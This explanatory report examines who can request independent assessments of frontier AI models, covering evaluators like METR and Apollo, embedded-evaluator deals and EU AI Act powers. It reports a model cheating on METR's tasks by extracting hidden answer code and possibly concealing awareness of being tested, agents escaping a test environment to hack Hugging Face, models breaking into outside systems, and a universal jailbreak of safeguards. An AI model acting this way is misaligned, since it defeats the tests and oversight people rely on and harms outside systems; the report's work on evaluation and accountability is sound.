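# Who may request an independent assessment of a frontier AI system, and can evaluators cope?

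## What is an independent assessment, and what can a right to request one mean?

An independent assessment of a frontier AI system is a technical examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people who do not work for the developer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as the newest GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic. Laws often define them by the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

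Developers test their own models before release and know them better than anyone else does. But they also earn money by releasing them, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer's safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders may also know things the developer does not, such as which step in making a pathogen is the hard one. Support for independent assessment has grown quickly in the United States. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and proposals from industry. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test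 if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the pledge is voluntary.

People in the field use several overlapping terms for this work. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring some property of a model or a company, "verification" for checking one specific claim, and "assessment" for either or both. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination of evidence, ending in assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. By their definition, nobody had carried out a full audit of a frontier developer by December 2025.

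### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit, funded by donations, that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to break their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and also tests models before release. Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

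### Four kinds of assessment

A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do in a field where skill could cause great harm, such as hacking, weapons biology or automating AI research. METR (2026) ran one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The staff gave the model software tasks of varying length to find its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

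The measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's standard method is to mark cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably.

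METR did not endorse any of these numbers. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's most important conclusion relied partly on the developer's own figures.

Apollo Research also had early access, and according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it found that the model's output mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's. The model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning them in its output. The second possibility would make every other result harder to interpret.

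In a test of safeguards, the testers assume the model has a dangerous ability and try to get past the protections that keep ordinary users from it. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in April 2026 with GPT-5.5, a model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. Six hours is in line with the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), which put the time to find such a jailbreak at several hours, up from minutes one model generation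 earlier, though the institute had still found some way round every system it tested.

An audit against a safety framework is about the company more than the model. Most frontier developers publish a framework that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do as its models approach them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for duties the policy might later impose, argued that Anthropic's deployed models carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of actions that could contribute to catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

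In a section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section using non-public material from Anthropic, and published an original and an updated version of its review. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. This is about as close as anyone has come to an audit against a company's own framework, and it covered only one section of one document.

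An investigation after an incident reconstructs what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. It invited three researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, at first for two days and in the end for six. It also reports that OpenAI limited them to part of one week of the two-month incident.

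Their report ran to 91 pages and was the fullest account to date. Even so, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said it had arguably missed the most important part, when the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI also handed over more than 1,000 very long transcripts, far too many to read, so the researchers used AI models to go through them. METR's chief scientist called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Six days is a short time to establish what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, which METR wants investigations of this kind to do, according to The Decoder.

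An assessment of any kind covers only what was examined at the time. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. More recently, Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the exact settings of a test.

### From request to publication

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how an assessment proceeds, and how many points there are at which somebody can end it.

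An assessment like METR's begins only when one side makes a request and the other accepts. METR has no legal right to access a developer's models. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. In practice, the developers decide which times and depths those are. A developer can therefore prevent an assessment by inviting nobody, or by declining an offer without giving a reason. An evaluator with no staff free, or one that will not accept the terms, can also prevent it. In METR's case, the terms included a standard non-disclosure agreement.

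An evaluator also needs access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" one, the raw text of the model's step-by-step reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. OpenAI could have withheld any of these, and METR would have had to do without it or abandon the assessment. Most evaluators get much less, usually the same public access as any customer.

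The evaluator is in charge during testing, though the developer can still withdraw access and everyone is under time pressure. The UK institute has described a plan that starts with quick automated tests and takes one to two weeks in all, including the report. A surprising result triggers manual work by specialists, and a serious one triggers expert attacks on the model and studies with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. Releasing the model during this work is not a refusal, but the tests can then no longer inform the decision to release. Nobody stopped the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating spoiled the main measurement.

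OpenAI regained control in the last two stages, the report and its publication. METR wrote the conclusions, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR said the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusion as a result of their review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

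Developers do use this kind of control. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data for a study of how fast the company was progressing, and METR also interviewed staff. METR, which takes no payment for such work, concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail it could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In that case readers at least knew about the redactions. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts are usually confidential and that developers sometimes do not name their outside evaluators, so an assessment can stall, or end badly for the developer, without the public knowing it took place. Published findings are also not binding. Transformer's complaint about GPT-5.5 was partly that OpenAI had no duty to listen.

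### Five meanings of a "right to request"

In every case so far the developer opened the door. Proposals to let other people set an assessment in motion often speak of a "right to request" one, and the phrase can mean at least five things:

1. **To ask.** Some body must accept the request and consider it, because the person who sends it has standing, that is, recognition by law or agreement as someone whose request counts.
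2. **To get a reasoned reply.** The body must answer yes or no and give grounds, which the requester can then dispute.
3. **To have the assessment done.** Once the requester meets the conditions, nobody may refuse. Some evaluator has to do the work and somebody has to pay for it.
4. **To get model access.** The developer must open up more than its public product. This is a power to compel, and it would normally belong to the evaluator or a regulator, not to the requester.
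5. **To see the results.** The requester gets the report, whole or redacted. This could extend to assessments that somebody else asked for.

Strictly speaking, a right to request an assessment need only entitle someone to ask and have the request considered. Entitlements to an assessment, to access and to results can exist separately. Evaluators can assess a system without special access by using the public product, and most do. Access without results is also common, since a non-disclosure agreement can keep the findings from everyone outside the contract. The burdens also fall on different people. Replies take up the time of whoever reads the requests, assessments take up the time of scarce experts, and access takes up the developer's engineering time and creates some risk of leaks.

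Suppose a hospital builds a tool on a frontier model to draft discharge letters. The developer updates the model, and doctors notice that the letters now sometimes leave out a drug allergy. The hospital cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. Brundage and colleagues argue that a check on a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also checked the model itself. They add that developers often update their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them.

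If the hospital had a right to request an assessment, it could send its examples, with patients' details removed, to a body that has to look at them. In the European Union, a firm that builds on such a model can already lodge a complaint with the AI Office. Elsewhere, the hospital can write to the developer or to METR, as anyone can, but it may get no reply.

A right to a reasoned reply would be useful even if the request were refused. The reply might be that the hospital's instructions to the model caused the fault, or that the fault is known and a fix is due next week. Either would help the hospital decide whether to switch the tool off.

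If the hospital had a right to the assessment itself, an evaluator would run the hospital's examples through the public version of the model and check whether it leaves out the allergies. It is not obvious who would do this, because the UK institute chose its areas of work by their potential for the greatest harm, and a faulty discharge letter is a marginal case at best. The test also wouldn't explain the cause. To find that, the evaluator would want the model as it was before the update and the developer's own test results, so the evaluator, but not the hospital, would need a right of access.

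Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports of the results to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The hospital would be in the last group, and a summary may be enough for it if it states which versions of the model have the fault and whether the fix worked.

Many hospitals, firms and public bodies build on the same few models. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can examine those models rigorously. If all these users could request an assessment, could the evaluators cope?

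## What happens when the developer invites and pays the evaluator?

Almost every assessment that went beyond the public product began with an invitation from the developer, so no evaluator has yet had to handle a large number of requests from users. When a company invites the evaluator, it can decide most of the important terms in advance, including who does the work, which version of the model they assess, how long they have, and what the public gets to read.

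These choices vary a good deal. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study whether the AI agents working inside each company might escape its control. The study covered the same four weeks at every company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigators were much tighter. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by the think tank IAPS on models that recognise tests, says that METR, Apollo Research and the American government's centre all lack the time and access that rigorous testing needs.

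Some evaluators, though not METR, also take the developer's money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. They also worried about evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

### Why developers want to choose

The Frontier Model Forum defends selective engagement on practical grounds. Its member companies use outsiders to confirm the companies' own work, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold. They also invite outsiders to study the same question with different methods, and sometimes they bring them in for their expertise or to add staff capacity. The Forum acknowledges that this last use has little to do with checking the company's claims.

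The Forum argues that a model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a narrow check, while one close to a threshold needs more. It is hard to compare different assessors' results without agreed technical standards. Rerunning a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Outsiders cannot repeat some tests unless the company reveals trade secrets or opens up systems that it cannot share securely. Outside criticism of a test's design is most useful early, while the developer can still change it.

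Most of these reasons justify being selective, but they don't show that the developer has to do the selecting. A regulator could also decide to assign scarce experts to a model close to a threshold rather than to a weaker one. Timing and secrecy are different, because only the developer knows when a test is about to be designed or which details would be useful to a competitor. Timing looks fixable, since a company can give notice. Secrecy is harder, and evaluators and companies fought over it in the autumn of 2026.

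### The embedded evaluators

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

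The voluntary White House pledge of the same month is much looser, since a company could fulfil it with a questionnaire. The pledge is part of what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Evaluators tried to make the promises more specific. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Among them were the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They asked companies to use evaluators that the companies do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and not to make any payment depend on the findings. They also asked each company to embed several organisations at once and let them publish their disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

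The signatories wanted evaluators to be able to talk to the board directly. Companies would have a limited time to redact, and could redact only to protect things like intellectual property, customers' information and public safety. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' data, and would be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings.

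Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It is also setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire.

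| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier at Anthropic, so far SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle tier at Anthropic | More information | The evaluator publishes without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute the redactions in public |
| Highest tier at Anthropic, so far METR | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Much the same as the middle tier |
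| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Apollo publishes. OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Goodfire's job includes debugging unwanted behaviour and improving alignment, which the Frontier Model Forum would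 probably class as extra help rather than a check.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four a good choice and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, though OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it may yet keep the pledge.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team routinely ignores a certain alarm, but no document records this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

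*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them blamed their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak candidly to an evaluator. The open letter's signatories asked for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but they asked for protection from retaliation only for the evaluators.

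The developer can also shape an assessment by framing the question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims, and Apollo's work at OpenAI follows that plan. For example, Apollo will assess the claims that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

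Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks this gets the order wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover every important question about losing control of AI. She would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and gather evidence. Apollo's method produces clearer verdicts, but Cotra's gives the evaluator more say over what the assessment is about, and so takes more of the power to request away from the company.

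### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

The best-documented recent case began before any of the embedded arrangements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the threats from misaligned models, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report sets out the misalignment threat most formally, as shown in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

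Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It thinks a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely, and that one that appears only in certain situations should do little harm on average. It adds that safeguards would probably stop much of whatever remained. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

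Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none changed a conclusion.

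Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for the next model, which will probably be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

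Even with this limited access, METR saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Sixteen days later METR published a review of another section of the same report, this time with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, and it also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. An invited evaluator published the sort of finding a company might prefer to make itself.

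METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the February report. It accepted that the risk was very low, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

METR has now accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk three times, each time finding something wrong or missing in how Anthropic reached it. A scrupulous evaluator would write such reviews if the company were right for poor reasons, but an evaluator hoping to be invited back might also write them, because the main conclusion is still friendly and the criticism is in the details. METR's criticism is blunt, which makes the first explanation more likely, at least in its case. Cotra's answer to such doubts is to publish the evidence, so that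 outside scientists can recognise an overly friendly evaluator by its reasoning.

The new terms still fall short here. METR was free to publish the overall conclusions of its study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In its text, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

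### "Let us back in"

Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI auditors, that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", she said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The evaluators are unnamed, and she gave no example of anyone softening a finding.

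Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted, and a strict agency risked losing business to a more lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie draw the same lesson from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found such incentives systematically bias findings towards what management wants.

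The comparison is a good one, but AI evaluators are in some ways in a weaker position than rating agencies. A bond was hard to sell without a rating, so the seller had to hire an agency. In most places a developer can release a model without any outside assessment, so it may drop a strict evaluator and not hire another. The reward can also be access rather than money. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR, METR would keep its donations but lose the internal data that make its reviews worth reading.

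SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, has made the harshest case against METR's arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such connections might well have to step aside.

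The point about authority seems more serious, because a company can switch off an evaluator's access whenever it likes, whereas a shared office may or may not affect a report. In a forum debate on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one participant similarly judged that evaluators' fear of losing technical access if they speak out is a better criticism than their personal connections.

Evaluators have some leverage, because a company that wants to reassure the public needs one of the few organisations with the reputation to do it. Anthropic held a veto over METR's October review but had given up that right for later work by the time the review came out.

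Inviting an evaluator can also help before the evaluator has written anything. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR in August when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

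### Who would gain the power to request?

Several proposals aim to reduce the developer's control over assessments. Most concern funding, and a useful question about each is who could start an assessment the developer didn't want.

An evaluator that takes no fee can turn down bad terms without having to lay anyone off, but the developer still decides whether to invite it. Refusing payment also works only for organisations with another source of income, so it would be a poor rule for the commercial evaluators that the field may need in order to grow.

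Donors can pay for work that no developer has asked for, and an evaluator with a grant can test any public model it likes. This shifts some of the power to request assessments to donors, who can decide whether more people in the field study loss of control or faulty discharge letters. But the evaluator still needs an invitation to test anything deeper than the public product. Koivula and Tlaie also call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

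Their alternative is a pooled AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what a large listed company pays its auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Siegel-Singh would have governments contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed pooling.

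The fund's managers, not the developer, would choose the evaluator, which would remove the part of the arrangement that most resembles bond ratings. Koivula and Tlaie want civil society to have a voice in running the fund, but they do not explain who could ask it for an assessment. If the fund acted only when a developer came forward, developers would still decide whether an assessment starts. They would also still control access and, unless the law made them contribute, could stop contributing after a bad report.

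Koivula and Tlaie would also make evaluators rotate, so that none works with one company for too long. This could take a lot of time from the few qualified evaluators, since each new team would have to learn the company's systems, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

A neutral clearing house could assign evaluators without handling all the money. When a developer announced a new model, the clearing house would pick an evaluator by rotation, by lot or by expertise, and the developer would pay a fixed fee. The developer could not choose its evaluator, and the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer because doing so would not bring it the next job.

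With a clearing house, evaluators would also give up some freedom to refuse assignments. If they could turn down any assignment, the unpopular ones might never get done, but if they had to accept every one, they would lose their main protection against bad terms. Standard terms would help, and some evaluators have begun to adopt AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets terms for evaluations. A clearing house is also the proposal that adapts most easily to requests from outsiders, because it would already have to receive notices and match them to evaluators. It could take a notice from a hospital as well as from OpenAI, though the developer could still refuse to give the evaluator more than public access.

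European rules expect developers of the riskiest AI models to involve external evaluators, and the EU AI Office wants to score those evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a good evaluator needs expertise in the relevant field, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but had questions and concerns, and they commented on the criteria for financial and managerial independence, among other things.

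Under such a system the developer would still send the invitation, but the AI Office would help decide how much the result counted. A company that hired a friendly and unqualified evaluator would presumably get little credit for it when the office checked its compliance. Established evaluators would gain and newcomers could easily lose, because evaluators build a track record mostly through invitations and much of their work is confidential. The AI Office seems aware of this. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, the office asks how to take account of work that evaluators cannot show. It also asks who should grade evaluators, whether individual evaluators should rotate, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report.

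Scoring evaluators could make it harder for a developer to hide behind a weak one, which none of the funding proposals does by itself. But a high score would not oblige any company to let an evaluator in, and it would not help a hospital that wanted an assessment when the developer did not.

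## What can the European Union and the United States compel?

The European Commission can require a developer to give an evaluator access to its model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information about a general-purpose AI model and access to the model itself, order changes, and fine companies that refuse. In the United States, the federal government mostly relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. A bill in Congress would give it binding powers over the largest developers, and a few states have passed their own laws.

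### How the EU's powers build on one another

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have longer to comply for models that were already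 on sale by then.

The AI Office usually starts by holding informal "technical compliance dialogues" with the company, which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice. The Commission may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. Much of the EU's supervision will therefore probably resemble the voluntary arrangements that developers already have with evaluators, except that companies will know the Commission can use those powers if they stop cooperating.

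The easiest formal power to use is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act already obliges it to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what information it wants, and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The EU's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also have the Commission send a request, but it must give good reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, according to RGPD's *Article 91*.

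Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office may evaluate a model to check its developer's compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For example, if the office asks a company about its hacking tests and the company's summary leaves out which version of the model it tested, the office could run the tests itself.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risk at EU level, and it does not have to ask for documents first. This typically follows a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel, but the words "in particular" in the article leave room for other triggers. On either ground, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

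The hospital with the faulty discharge letters would struggle to meet either ground. A missing drug allergy is dangerous for the patient, but it is hardly a systemic risk to the EU. The hospital's best argument would probably be about compliance. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, so the hospital could argue that the developer had not disclosed the updated model's limitations.

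### What an evaluator could see

Article 92 lets the Commission ask for access to a model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it, or through other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

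The Commission can demand the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can also demand access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. It can demand the same access as the developer's own employees, and more if the evaluation calls for it. It sets the deadline and can specify how quickly the model must respond. The access it demands need only be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not obstruct it by technical means.

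The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in its logs, work out what the evaluators are looking for, and even train its next model on the questions.

These terms go beyond the agreements that evaluators negotiated in the autumn of 2026. Even METR's tier of access at Anthropic excludes model architecture. The invited evaluators are better off in one way, because Article 92, which covers models, makes no provision for interviewing staff, who may know about problems that no document records. The AI Office has wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model than over the model itself. Mondaq reports that the Office can inspect the company's premises and conduct interviews when it investigates such a system.

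The AI Office can do an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a separate procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Developers can object that an expert fails the legal criteria, but they can't pick a replacement. The Commission may end an appointment because of such an objection only if the developer proves it "manifestly and unequivocally".

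When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider any contract the expert had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't automatically bar METR or Apollo, two of the best-known evaluators, but their agreements with developers may now count against them.

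### Corrective measures and fines

After an evaluation, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before any of this. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments at that stage, then under *Article 93* the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This lets the developer propose its own remedy, and may fix a problem sooner than a contested order would.

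The Commission can skip most of these steps if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without a completed evaluation. It does need a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties, or for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to respond,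 and let it see the file.

A company that wanted to delay an evaluation could therefore refuse access and argue about the fine. This would be risky, since the Commission might also treat the refusal as a reason to act against the model. But the Act gives evaluators no physical means of entering a company's servers, so access still depends on the company choosing to cooperate.

### The first requests, and no evaluation so far

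The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power. Mätzler, a lawyer well placed to know because he represents developers before the AI Office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq gives 29 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

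The Commission's requests covered copyright and the training-data summaries that developers must publish. They also covered safety and security, including how developers monitor models after release and use independent external evaluations. The Commission has not published the answers. The requests followed the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach of the rules.

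The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores a request about a general-purpose model can face a fine, according to Mondaq. The simple requests that the AI Act allows companies to ignore concern AI systems.

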